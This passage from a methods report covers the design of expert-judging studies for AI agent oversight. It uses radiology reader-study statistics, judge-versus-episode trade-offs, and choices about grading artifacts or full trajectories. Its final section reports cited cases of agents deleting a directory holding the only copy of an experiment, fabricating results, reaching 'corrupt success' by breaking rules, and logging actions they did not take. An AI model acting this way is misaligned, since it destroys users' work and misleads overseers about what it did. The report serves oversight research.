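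### Why more episodes can't replace judges

Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, divide each score into an average, an effect of the condition, and several random parts that belong to the judge, the episode or a combination of the two with the condition. In a fully crossed study, a judge's general skill affects both conditions equally, and so does an episode's general difficulty. These parts cancel out when researchers compare the conditions. With *J* judges and *N* episodes, the variance of the measured difference is

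2(σ²TR/*J* + σ²TC/*N* + σ²TRC/(*JN*)).

The letters stand for test, reader and case, and each term is a variance component:

- σ²TR reflects how much the effect of the condition varies between judges. One judge may gain a lot from AI critiques and another nothing.
- σ²TC reflects how much the effect varies between episodes. A critique may point straight to the missing patients in one episode and overlook the fault in another.
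- σ²TRC covers whatever is specific to one judge on one episode under one condition, including a judge's inconsistency from one reading to the next.

Suppose the values are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.085. Hillis and Schartz show that σ²TR is half the variance of the readers' true gains, so a value of 0.005 means the gains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If critiques add 10 points on average, about one judge in six would do worse with them than without.

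| Judges | Episodes | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 5.8 points | 18 points |
| 6 | 400 | 4.3 points | 15 points |
| 6 | Unlimited | 4.1 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 40 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| 3 | Unlimited | 5.8 points | 33 points |

With unlimited episodes, only the first term remains, and it depends entirely on the number of judges. Using ten times as many episodes lowers the minimum detectable effect from 18 to 15 points, while doubling the number of judges instead lowers it to 13.

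Three judges with unlimited episodes have the same standard error as six judges with 40 episodes, but a much larger minimum detectable effect. The standard error has to be estimated, and three judges give very little information about how much judges differ. The minimum detectable effect is therefore more than five standard errors, instead of the usual 2.8.

### Sizing a study from pilot data

The most common analysis, which Obuchowski and Rockette proposed, models each reader's overall performance under each method instead of the individual verdicts. That performance is the sum of an average, the effect of the method, the reader's skill, the reader's own response to the method, and an error. The errors are correlated because all the readers read the same cases, so an easy set of cases, for example, raises every reader's measured performance.

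Three covariances describe this correlation. Cov₁ is for the same reader under different methods, Cov₂ for different readers under the same method, and Cov₃ for different readers under different methods. Researchers can estimate them with the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time and records how the readers' results move together. If σ²ε is the variance of the errors, the variance of the difference between two methods is

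(2/*J*)(σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov₁ + (*J* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)).

For plain accuracy, this is the earlier formula in another form, with Cov₂ − Cov₃ equal to σ²TC/*N* and σ²ε − Cov₁ equal to (σ²TC + σ²TRC)/*N*. The Obuchowski–Rockette version also works for measures that aren't simple averages of scores, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which radiologists often use. Readers rate how confident they are that each case is abnormal, and the AUC is the probability that a random abnormal case gets a higher rating than a random normal one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

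To plan a study, researchers estimate these quantities from a pilot. The error variance and the covariances shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases, while σ²TR stays the same. A program can then search for numbers of readers and cases that give 80% power.

Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study of two kinds of MRI scan for detecting a tear in the aorta. Five radiologists read scans of 114 patients, and the AUCs of the two scan types differed by 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. To detect a difference of 0.05, a new study would need 213 cases with five readers, 170 with six or 134 with eight. Three readers would not be enough even with 2,000 cases.

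With five readers, the required number of cases drops from 213 to 126 if the analysis treats those five as the only readers of interest, so that its conclusions don't have to extend to new readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend this "fixed-reader" analysis for studies with fewer than four readers. For conclusions about readers in general, they advise using at least four and preferably more. The minimum of four is a judgement about how many people can plausibly represent a profession, and it doesn't guarantee adequate power.

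### Crossed, nested and split-plot layouts

In a nested layout, each judge works under only one condition, so differences in general skill between judges no longer cancel out and the study needs more people. In the MRI example, eight readers in a fully crossed study would make 2,144 readings. A nested study with about the same power and number of cases would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings. Nesting is sometimes unavoidable, for example when readers are trained in only one of the methods.

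A split-plot layout reduces the work by dividing the cases among the readers. In one version, each block of readers shares a block of cases and reads them under every method. In another, each reader has a separate set of cases. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* used the second version to test an AI aid for finding prostate cancer on MRI. Each of the 16 readers read 30 cases with and without the aid, for a total of 960 readings of 480 cases. A fully crossed study would have needed 15,360 readings.

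The table applies these layouts to 40 episodes at the running example's prices of $324 per judgement and $700 for the agent run and reference verdict. When judges' skills don't fully cancel, the calculation needs two more variance components, which the example sets at 0.01 for general skill and 0.03 for a judge's particular aptitude for an episode (σ²RC). With these values, two judges working under different conditions would give discordant verdicts on 30% of episodes, as in the previous section.

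| Layout for 40 episodes | Judges | Judgements | Judging hours | Total cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 6 | 480 | 1,037 | $183,520 | 5.8 points |
| Nested, six judges per condition | 12 | 480 | 1,037 | $183,520 | 8.3 points |
| Two blocks, each with three judges and 20 episodes | 6 | 240 | 518 | $105,760 | 6.4 points |
| Separate episodes for each judge, read under both conditions | 6 | 80 | 173 | $53,920 | 8.3 points |
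| Different judges for the two readings of an episode | 6 | 80 | 173 | $53,920 | 9.2 points |

The fully crossed layout, in which every judge grades every episode, is the most precise for a given number of judges and episodes, but it uses expert hours inefficiently. Splitting the judges and episodes into two blocks halves the judging hours and raises the standard error only from 5.8 to 6.4 points.

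Only the last two layouts fit within $60,000. In the first, judges read each episode twice and may remember it. The second avoids this carry-over and still has every judge work under both conditions, so differences in general skill cancel out. Differences in judges' aptitude for particular episodes remain, which raises the standard error from 8.3 to 9.2 points. Spending the whole budget on this layout covers 44 episodes and gives a minimum detectable effect of about 25 points. The earlier figure of 23 left out differences in how much each judge gains.

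The budget would also allow a fully crossed study with six judges and 13 episodes. If the judges remembered nothing from episodes they had already graded, its standard error would be 8.3 points, slightly lower than the 8.8 points for 44 episodes with different judges. But this comparison depends on how much the critique's effect varies between episodes. If that variance, σ²TC, were 0.05 instead of 0.02, and σ²TRC were correspondingly smaller, the standard error would rise to 10.4 points with 13 episodes and stay at 8.8 with 44.

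### A month between readings

In many reader studies, the same person reads a case twice. Researchers often leave at least a month between the readings, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014). The gap was two months in the paper's own study of colon scans.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women without AI help over six weeks. After a one-month gap, they read the same images in a new order with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. The new order made it harder to remember a case by its position. But all the unaided readings came first, so any improvement from practice counted as a benefit of the AI. The prostate study avoided this problem by using the AI on half of each reader's cases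 in the first session and on the other half in the second.

A month is probably enough to forget most of 500 mammograms, but not a striking fault in a long episode.

### Enriching the sample with abnormal cases

Many diseases affect fewer than 10% of the people tested. If 5% of 500 women had breast cancer, the sample would include only 25 cancers, too few to measure how often readers miss one. Goh and colleagues therefore chose 250 women with cancer and 250 without. This practice, called enrichment, resembles the balancing of sound and faulty episodes described earlier. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review of 51 studies, found that four enriched their samples with disease and 11 selected difficult cases.

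Enriching a sample with faulty episodes can change which condition appears more accurate. Suppose a critique helps judges reject 80% of faulty episodes instead of 60%, but also makes them more suspicious, so they accept only 80% of sound episodes instead of 90%. The critique raises accuracy from 75% to 80% when half of the episodes are faulty, but lowers it from 87% to 80% when 10% are faulty. Researchers should report accuracy on faulty and sound episodes separately, then recalculate overall accuracy using the share of faulty episodes expected in practice.

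That recalculation assumes judges behave as they would in practice, but people may search harder when they expect many faults. Goh and colleagues did not tell readers that the sample was enriched, whereas an earlier section of this report recommended telling judges the share of faulty episodes. Informing everyone seems safer for a comparison of conditions, because uninformed judges may form different expectations under each one. But informed judges may be more vigilant than they would be at work, so researchers shouldn't present the resulting accuracy as an estimate for ordinary practice.

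### ClinGeX: a design for slow cases

A study of ClinGeX, an AI agent that helps specialists interpret genetic data, is closer to agent oversight than most reader studies. For *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 professionals and prepared 135 cases. Participants worked without AI, with the general chatbot DeepSeek or with ClinGeX. On the slowest kind of case, those without AI reported a median of 60 minutes per case.

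The study had three separate experiments, each with 15 readers and 45 cases of one kind. Each reader completed nine cases over two weeks, three under each condition. Three different readers read each case, one under each condition. A panel of experts who didn't know which condition a reader had worked under decided whether free-text conclusions were correct.

| Correct conclusions | Without AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
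|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a genetic variant | 22% | 16% | 51% |
| Explaining a rare disease | 29% | 31% | 58% |
| Choosing the next step in cancer care | 31% | 20% | 64% |

ClinGeX raised accuracy by a statistically significant 30 percentage points or so over no AI in each of three experiments. With 45 verdicts per condition, a simple calculation gives a standard error of nearly 10 points for each gain, so each experiment had good power to detect only gains of roughly 27 points or more. Significant results from studies this small often exaggerate the effect. But the gains were similar across three experiments with different readers and cases, so chance is a less likely explanation.

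The statistical model accounted for differences in reader skill and case difficulty, but not for variation between readers in how much ClinGeX helped them (σ²TR). With 15 readers, this omission matters little. If readers' gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for classifying variants would rise from about 9.7 to 9.9. The omission would matter more with six judges. The 45 rare-disease cases came from only 25 patients, so they may contain less information than 45 unrelated cases, even though Zheng and colleagues never gave one reader two cases from the same patient.

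ClinGeX's participants used AI to do a task, whereas judges in an oversight experiment assess work that an AI has already done. The same layout can be used for both. The last row of the layout table shows the version with two conditions.

### DALPHIN: when nobody can read everything

In *DALPHIN* (2026), Lems, Moonemans and colleagues compared AI models with pathologists on questions about microscope images. They collected 300 cases but considered it infeasible for pathologists at every level of expertise to review them all. Thirty-one pathologists therefore read a subset of 115. One expert and three non-experts reviewed each case, and two people with intermediate expertise also reviewed 60 of the cases. Each pathologist reviewed between three and 55 cases.

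DALPHIN is less useful than ClinGeX as a template for comparing oversight conditions because it did not test whether AI help makes pathologists more accurate. It does show the drawback of using one expert per case. If a kidney disease expert scores poorly, researchers can't tell whether the expert was weak or the cases were hard. To calculate confidence intervals, Lems and colleagues resampled the questions, picking one person at random each time when several had answered. They did not resample the expert group as a whole, so the intervals don't fully reflect how the results would change with other experts.

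Lems and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between PathChat+, a model built for pathology, and experts on four of six tasks. This doesn't establish that the model matches experts in general, since a different group of experts might have scored higher or lower.

### What changes with agent episodes

The main obstacle is reading time. The radiologists in Goh and colleagues' study each read 500 cases in six weeks. At 2.16 hours per judgement, 500 agent episodes would take one judge 1,080 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work. Even the MRI study used as a pilot had 1,140 readings, which would cost about $369,000 at the running example's prices. A group with $60,000 can't afford a pilot of that size, let alone the larger study that would follow.

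Reference verdicts are also less certain for agent episodes than for radiology cases. Goh and colleagues confirmed cancers by biopsy, and confirmed most of the other cases by checking that no cancer appeared within two years. No similar test can establish whether a long statistical report is acceptable. Some medical studies have this problem too. In DALPHIN, the reference answer came from the pathologist who contributed the case, and Lems and colleagues caution that even experts disagree. But radiology archives contain many cases with a known outcome, so researchers can enrich a sample without obtaining a new reference verdict on every candidate case.

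Radiologists can also borrow variance estimates from earlier studies. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 studies in which the correlation between one reader's errors under two methods ranged from 0.35 to 0.59, but all 20 reuse data from two original studies. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers rarely publish such estimates. No comparable collection seems to exist for people who judge agent work.

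### Forty episodes and six judges

Several parts of the template still work at this size. Each judge can work under both conditions, each episode can have a verdict under both, and the experts who set the reference verdicts can remain unaware of the condition. Researchers can also state whether their conclusions apply only to these six judges or to the whole profession. A hospital that wants to know whether critiques help its own six reviewers can use the fixed-reader analysis, which lowers the standard error in the example from 9.2 to 8.2 points.

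The analysis can still account for both judges and episodes. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), which had 32 readers, used a two-way bootstrap. This method repeatedly and independently draws new samples of the study's readers and patients, then recalculates the result each time. The study kept each reader's aided and unaided answers about a patient together. The researchers also checked their main model against one that let the effect of AI differ between readers. With six judges, the bootstrap is less reliable because it can only resample the same six people. On average, it underestimates the variance between judges by about a sixth.

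The variance components become very unstable. Each judge would give about seven verdicts per condition, on different episodes, so differences in difficulty don't cancel out within one judge's results. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error of one judge's gain is √(2 × 0.25/6.7), or about 27 points, which is too large to detect true differences of 10 points between judges. In about half of such studies, the estimate of σ²TR would be zero or negative, even though the true value is 0.005. An analysis that then assumes all judges gain equally would report a standard error of about 8.4 points instead of 9.2. It is better to assume a plausible value for σ²TR and show how the result changes with other values. For example, if judges' gains had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the standard error would be 11.6 points.

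If each episode has only one verdict per condition, the study can't separate σ²TC from σ²TRC. When a critique appears to help on one episode, the reason may be the critique, the episode or the two judges who read it. Such a study can estimate the average effect, but it can't show whether a later study should pay for more judges per episode. *QICOM* (2026), which presents software for comparing medical images, proposes a feasibility study with eight readers and 24 cases, four of them shown again without the readers' knowledge. The repeats measure each reader's consistency, but a judge would notice a repeated two-hour episode. *QICOM* also says that calculating the size of a confirmatory study requires a pilot.

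Separate results for faulty and sound episodes are much less precise than overall accuracy. With 20 episodes of each kind, the minimum detectable effect for catching faults is about 34 points, even if only 30% of the faulty episodes are discordant. The study should still report both results with their intervals.

The AUC is a poor choice for a study this small. Mallett and colleagues found that readers of colon scans typically raised a false alarm for only two of 107 patients, so the fitted curve depended heavily on the confidence ratings for those two cases. One reader rated them 40 and 50, which gave an AUC of 0.84. Raising both ratings to 70 increased the AUC to 0.96, although greater confidence in a false alarm should never improve a reader's score. With 20 sound episodes, judges may raise even fewer false alarms. Mallett and colleagues recommend reporting how often readers recognise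 abnormal and normal cases. For agent episodes, these measures are the share of faulty episodes that judges reject and the share of sound ones they accept.

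## More episodes or more judges per episode

In the paired study, $60,000 buys 44 episodes with one judge under each condition. It would buy 30 with two judges under each condition, or 13 with six. Extra judges make the result on each episode more reliable but leave fewer episodes to average over.

### The best number of judges

Survey researchers face the same choice in two-stage sampling, such as when they decide how many schools to visit and how many pupils to test in each. *On Optimizing Multi-Level Designs* (Headrick and Zumbo, 2005) traces the standard solution to a 1955 paper by Brooks.

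Suppose a study has *n* episodes, with *k* judges under each condition. Two kinds of noise affect the measured difference:

- The episode variance, σ²ₑ, reflects how much the critique's true effect differs between episodes.
- The judgement variance, σ²ⱼ, reflects how much the result on one episode depends on which two people judge it, one with the critique and one without.

Averaging over *k* pairs of judges reduces only the judgement variance, so the variance of the measured difference is

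(σ²ₑ + σ²ⱼ/*k*)/*n*.

Let *c*ₑ be the cost of an episode before anyone judges it, and *c*ⱼ the cost of one pair of judgements. A budget *B* buys *n* = *B*/(*c*ₑ + *kc*ⱼ) episodes. The variance is then proportional to

(σ²ₑ + σ²ⱼ/*k*)(*c*ₑ + *kc*ⱼ) = σ²ₑ*c*ₑ + σ²ⱼ*c*ⱼ + *k*σ²ₑ*c*ⱼ + σ²ⱼ*c*ₑ/*k*.

Only the last two terms depend on *k*. One grows as *k* increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

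*k*\* = √((*c*ₑ/*c*ⱼ) × (σ²ⱼ/σ²ₑ)).

In the running example, the agent run and reference verdict cost $700 and a pair of judgements costs $648. If the judgement variance equals the episode variance, the best number of judges per condition is 1.04. If it is four times the episode variance, the best number is 2.08. When the formula gives less than one, researchers should use one judge, as the lecture *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* advises for the equivalent survey problem.

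Disagreement rates show roughly which case applies. Suppose verdicts from different conditions disagree on 30% of episodes, as assumed earlier. If two judges under the same condition disagree on 24%, the judgement variance is about 0.24 and the episode variance is the remaining 0.06, a quarter as large. If they disagree on only 15%, the two variances are equal. At these costs, a second judge per condition is worth paying for if judges under the same condition disagree on more than about 19% of episodes.

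The best number of judges per episode also depends on prices. If the reference verdict is free, *c*ₑ falls to $100 and one judge is best even when the judgement variance is four times as large. With that same variance, three judges are best if the agent run costs $1,000. Longer tasks don't change the best number of judges as long as every cost grows in proportion.

### How much a wrong choice costs

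Researchers rarely know the two variances in advance, but a moderately wrong guess does little harm.

| Judges per condition | Episodes | Total judgements | Minimum detectable effect, equal variances | Minimum detectable effect, fourfold judgement variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 88 | 23 points | 23 points |
| 2 | 30 | 120 | 24 points | 22 points |
| 3 | 22 | 132 | 27 points | 22 points |
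| 4 | 18 | 144 | 29 points | 23 points |
| 6 | 13 | 156 | 32 points | 25 points |

Headrick and Zumbo quote William Cochran, who called the range of choices that keep 90% of the best precision (one divided by the variance) "striking". Cochran also considered it unusual for the higher level, here the episodes, to account for less than 5% or more than 50% of the variance. Within those limits, the judgement variance is between one and 19 times the episode variance, and the best number of judges per condition in the running example is between 1.0 and 4.5. Two judges per condition keep at least 90% of the best precision throughout that range, but one judge keeps only 70% when the judgement variance is 19 times the episode variance.

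Two judges are therefore the safer choice if precision is all that matters. With the variance components assumed in the section on radiology, a second judge per condition lowers the standard error from 8.8 to 8.3 points. But each episode then needs four people who haven't seen it before, and the total judging time rises from 190 to 259 hours. A balanced sample would also contain 15 faulty episodes instead of 22, so the study would cover fewer kinds of fault. Many groups would reasonably forgo the half-point gain and keep the 44 episodes with one judge per condition.

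The formula divides a budget well but doesn't show whether the budget is large enough. In one of Headrick and Zumbo's examples, the best design for a $12,500 budget has 22 subjects per group, but reaching 90% power takes 65 per group and $36,400. Likewise, no design in the table comes close to detecting a gain of 10 points.

### Several runs of the same task

Agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers also have to decide how many episodes of each task to include. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, even though the software started in the same state each time.

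It might seem that such an erratic agent needs several runs per task. But new tasks average out the randomness of runs as well as repeated runs do, and they also average out differences between tasks. With *T* tasks, *m* runs per task and *k* judges per condition, the variance is

(σ²ₜ + σ²ᵣ/*m* + σ²ⱼ/(*mk*))/*T*,

where σ²ₜ is the variance between tasks and σ²ᵣ the variance between runs of one task. For a fixed total of *mT* runs, only the first term depends on how researchers divide them, and it is smallest with one run per task.

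*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a budget of 400 runs, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47%.

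Their measurements show how much the balance can vary. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, differences between questions accounted for 30% of the variance in GPT-4o's results at the hardest level and 77% of the variance in GPT-5's at the easiest. These figures are for variance in the agents' success. An oversight study would need the equivalent figures for the effect of a critique, which could be quite different.

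Repeated runs make sense when tasks are expensive to write. Suppose a new task costs $1,200, or eight expert hours, and each run with its reference verdict and pair of judgements costs $1,348. The square-root formula then gives 0.9 runs per task if the variance within tasks equals the variance between them, and 1.9 if it is four times as large. Repeated runs are also the only way to add data once researchers have used every suitable task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a 30-question pilot on multiple-choice exams, whose results similarly favoured adding questions first and varying the prompt only after the questions ran out.

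METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a human review of one run per task. An agent attempted 18 issues from two open-source software projects, and automatic tests scored its runs. METR picked one run per issue at random and had time to review 15. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 reviewed solutions was ready to merge into the project. If the issues are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of mergeable solutions is 18%. In about the same time, METR could have reviewed two runs per issue, but for only seven issues.

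Choosing the run at random mattered because picking each issue's best run would have made the agent look more reliable than it was. But with only one run per issue, METR's reviews can't show how often the agent would produce a mergeable solution on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

Researchers who repeat tasks should not count each run as a new task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their basic formula for a confidence interval, although their later formula separates tasks from runs.

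The priorities change if the conclusions concern only the tasks in the study. A hospital that repeats the same five analyses every month doesn't need to generalise to other tasks, so differences between tasks don't add uncertainty to its estimate. The hospital can make that estimate as precise as it likes by running those five analyses more times.

### Evidence for single ratings

Several studies have tested whether it is better to spread a fixed number of human ratings over more items or to collect more ratings per item. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), 60 people rated summaries of 100 news articles, with three people rating each summary. In simulations based on these ratings, studies with more articles and one rating per summary always had more power to detect differences between summarisation systems.

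Steen and Markert found that systems' average scores were reliable even though raters agreed little on individual summaries. For coherence, agreement was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But when they split the data into halves with different raters and articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with professional translators, who are more like the experts in an oversight study. Three translators marked the errors in each translation of 181 documents, by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. The researchers then drew smaller studies from this data and measured how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Results were consistently more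 stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings and half as many documents.

Crowdsourced studies mostly favor rating more examples over collecting more ratings per example. *GENIE* (2021) had three ratings for each of 360 examples, and collecting one rating on three times as many examples noticeably reduced the variance. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) reports that single ratings took less work to reach an equally confident decision. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which evaluated explanations of what artificial neurons respond to, two ratings per input were usually best, or one when the analysis also used estimates from an AI model.

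### Evidence for many ratings

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that it can be better to collect as many as 100 ratings per item. They simulated people and two AI models rating offensive comments, with one model matching people's ratings better than the other. With a fixed total of 2,500 ratings, more ratings per comment made it easier to tell the models apart by their average distance from people's ratings. When they instead counted the comments on which each model came closer to people's ratings, it was better to have more comments with fewer ratings each.

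Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended this work to categorical ratings in *Forest vs Tree*. For every dataset, no more than 1,000 ratings were needed to distinguish the models on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the pattern in *Building better AI benchmarks*: more items are generally better for measuring accuracy against the majority vote, while capturing the range of opinion requires more raters.

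The best number of ratings per item varies by task. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave each one. When the metric was accuracy against the majority vote, one rating per item was best for toxic comments, but 40 were best for the safety of chatbot conversations. Ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look too strong. With 5,000 ratings of the conversations, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when it included them.

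| Source | Material | What the study compares | Best use of a fixed number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert | News summaries | Average scores of systems | One rating per summary |
| Riley and colleagues | Translations | Ranking of systems by average score | One rating per translation |
| Homan and colleagues | Offensive comments | Distance from people's average rating | Up to 100 ratings per comment |
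| Pandita and colleagues | Toxic comments | Accuracy against the majority vote | One rating per comment |
| Pandita and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | Accuracy against the majority vote | 40 ratings per conversation |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies estimate different things. An average over items stays accurate even with one noisy rating per item, because the noise cancels out. But measuring how far a model is from public opinion on each item requires several ratings per item. Suppose 60% of people find a comment offensive, and one model predicts 60% while another predicts 50%. A single rating is either 0% or 100%, so the models miss it by 48 and 50 points on average. With 100 ratings, the observed share is usually close to 60%, and the average misses are about 4 and 10 points.

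Raters also differ more on some questions than on others. A majority vote among a few people is unstable when opinion on a conversation's safety is nearly evenly split, which may be why 40 ratings did better there. Homan and colleagues also gave each simulated model as many responses per item as there were human ratings, so some of the benefit of "more ratings" came from more model outputs.

An oversight experiment compares average accuracy, so it resembles the translation and summary studies more than the studies of offensive comments. But all of these studies hold the number of ratings fixed and treat a new item as free. When *c*ₑ is zero, one rating per item is always best under the square-root formula. In the running example, a new episode costs $700 before anyone judges it, so good results with single ratings of translations don't rule out a second judge per episode.

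### When a second judge is needed anyway

A study with one judge per condition can't separate differences between episodes from differences between judges (see the section on radiology). A second verdict on the same episode under the same condition makes it possible to separate them.

Researchers should score the two verdicts separately and average the scores. If they combine verdicts by majority vote or let the judges confer, they measure a panel's accuracy, which may be higher than that of a reviewer working alone.

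Extra experts are especially valuable for reference verdicts. In the running example, two experts spend two hours each on every reference verdict. Suppose they agree 71% of the time, as GDPval's graders did, and settle disagreements no better than chance. Under the assumptions used for GDPval earlier, the reference is then right about 82% of the time. The true gain would have to be about 36 points to produce a measured gain of 23 points, the smallest that the paired study can reliably detect.

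A third expert could settle the 29% of episodes that are disputed for $300 each, which adds $87 to the average cost of an episode. The budget would then cover 41 episodes instead of 44, but the references would be right about 92% of the time and the required true gain would fall to about 29 points. This helps more than any change in the number of judges in the earlier table. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the third expert is as accurate on disputed episodes as on others.

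### Double-grading a random subset

Researchers can measure disagreement between judges by adding a second judge to only some episodes. For example, $60,000 pays for 40 episodes with one judge per condition, plus a second judge under both conditions for nine of them. The minimum detectable effect stays between 23 and 24 points, so measuring disagreement this way barely reduces precision.

The nine episodes provide 18 comparisons between judges working under the same condition. If the true disagreement rate is 24%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 points. That is probably precise enough to detect a disagreement rate of 50%, which unclear instructions might cause. It is not precise enough to distinguish a rate of 15%, where one judge per condition is better, from 24%, where two are better, but choosing wrongly between them makes little difference.

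Researchers should randomly choose which episodes get a second judge before judging starts, and judges shouldn't know which ones were chosen. If second judges read only the episodes that look difficult, the measured disagreement rate will be higher than the rate for the whole study. Researchers who want more second readings of difficult episodes can randomly select a larger share of them and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

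*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, has two people rate every response in one class of question that needs human coding, but only samples of 25% and 15% in two other classes. For 12 AI systems, this comes to 14,400 judgements and about 576 hours of work. The 15% sample can shrink to 10% if raters agree well enough. Such samples can be large at 25 judgements an hour, but when each judgement takes over two hours, even a 25% sample of 40 episodes adds about 43 hours.

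## Grading the final artifact, sampled segments or the full trajectory

Experts can also save time by reading less of each episode. They can read only the final artifact, or the artifact and a few segments of the trajectory, instead of the whole record. This saving is meant for the experts who set the reference verdicts, because limiting what the judges read would change the oversight condition.

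In the running example, a reference verdict takes four expert hours. Suppose the expert spends one hour on the agent's report and three on its trajectory.

| What the experts read | Time | Cost | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final artifact | 1 hour | $150 | Whether the result looks usable | Side effects, invented evidence and luck |
| Artifact and 10% of segments | 1.3 hours | $195 | How common faults are across many episodes | Most isolated faults in any one episode |
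| Artifact and full trajectory | 4 hours | $600 | How the agent got its result and what else it changed | Faults the experts overlook and events missing from the record |

Basing reference verdicts on reports alone would let the paired study cover 66 episodes instead of 44 and lower its minimum detectable effect from 23 to 19 points, but missed faults could cancel this benefit. If the report doesn't reveal a fault that should have led to rejection in 10% of episodes, the reference is right 90% of the time, and the true gain must be about 24 points to produce a measured gain of 19.

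The problem is worse if an AI critique points judges to faults that appear only in the trajectory. A judge who rightly rejects the work would then score 0, so the critique's main benefit would count against it in the study.

### What a usable result can hide

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent trajectories from software, computer-use and science tasks. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the project passed its check and counted as solved. In another run that counted as solved, the agent made up a result instead of calculating it. A safety audit with AI judges found 65 unsafe actions across the trajectories, three quarters of them irreversible.

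Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a less dramatic side effect, in which an agent asked to compare shipping options for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart. They recommend a separate pass through the trajectory to look for side effects, because nobody can list every unwanted action in a rubric beforehand.

A correct answer can also be partly luck. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents together answered a trivia question correctly but wasted eight search cycles. When one agent had to confirm that the man in the answer was an actor, it reasoned that he was a software engineer and then replied "yes".

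*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reaches by breaking the rules. It reports that about 27% of GPT-5's successes on customer-service tasks were corrupt, compared with 76% to 78% for a Mistral model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes this from "false success", where the agent reports that it has finished but the outcome is wrong. Experts can often detect a false success by checking the environment, for example by searching the database for a flight reservation the agent said it made, but they usually have to read the trajectory to detect a corrupt success.

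Other studies find flaws in many successful runs. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations of procedure in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detour or a repeated loop in 51% of successful runs on phone apps.

These percentages overstate how much of the work is unacceptable. One of the violations in *Willful Disobedience* was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the outcome. A detour on a phone may add only a few seconds. Researchers therefore need to decide before grading which faults justify rejecting an episode. In the hospital analysis, a wrong turn that the agent corrected would probably be acceptable, while overwriting the hospital's original records would not.

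### People can read the trajectory and still miss the fault

In the study of a web agent described earlier, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three experiments with twelve people each. In the first, participants supervised the agent on three tasks. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a food order, although the cart contained only two. On the aquarium task, the agent guessed a child's ticket price in six runs, and only three participants noticed.

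In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The full trajectory was always available. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each format had its own set of three tasks, so the checklist tasks may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

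The third experiment tested a new display that linked the checklist to the trajectory. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display did not clearly improve accuracy, as the first section described.

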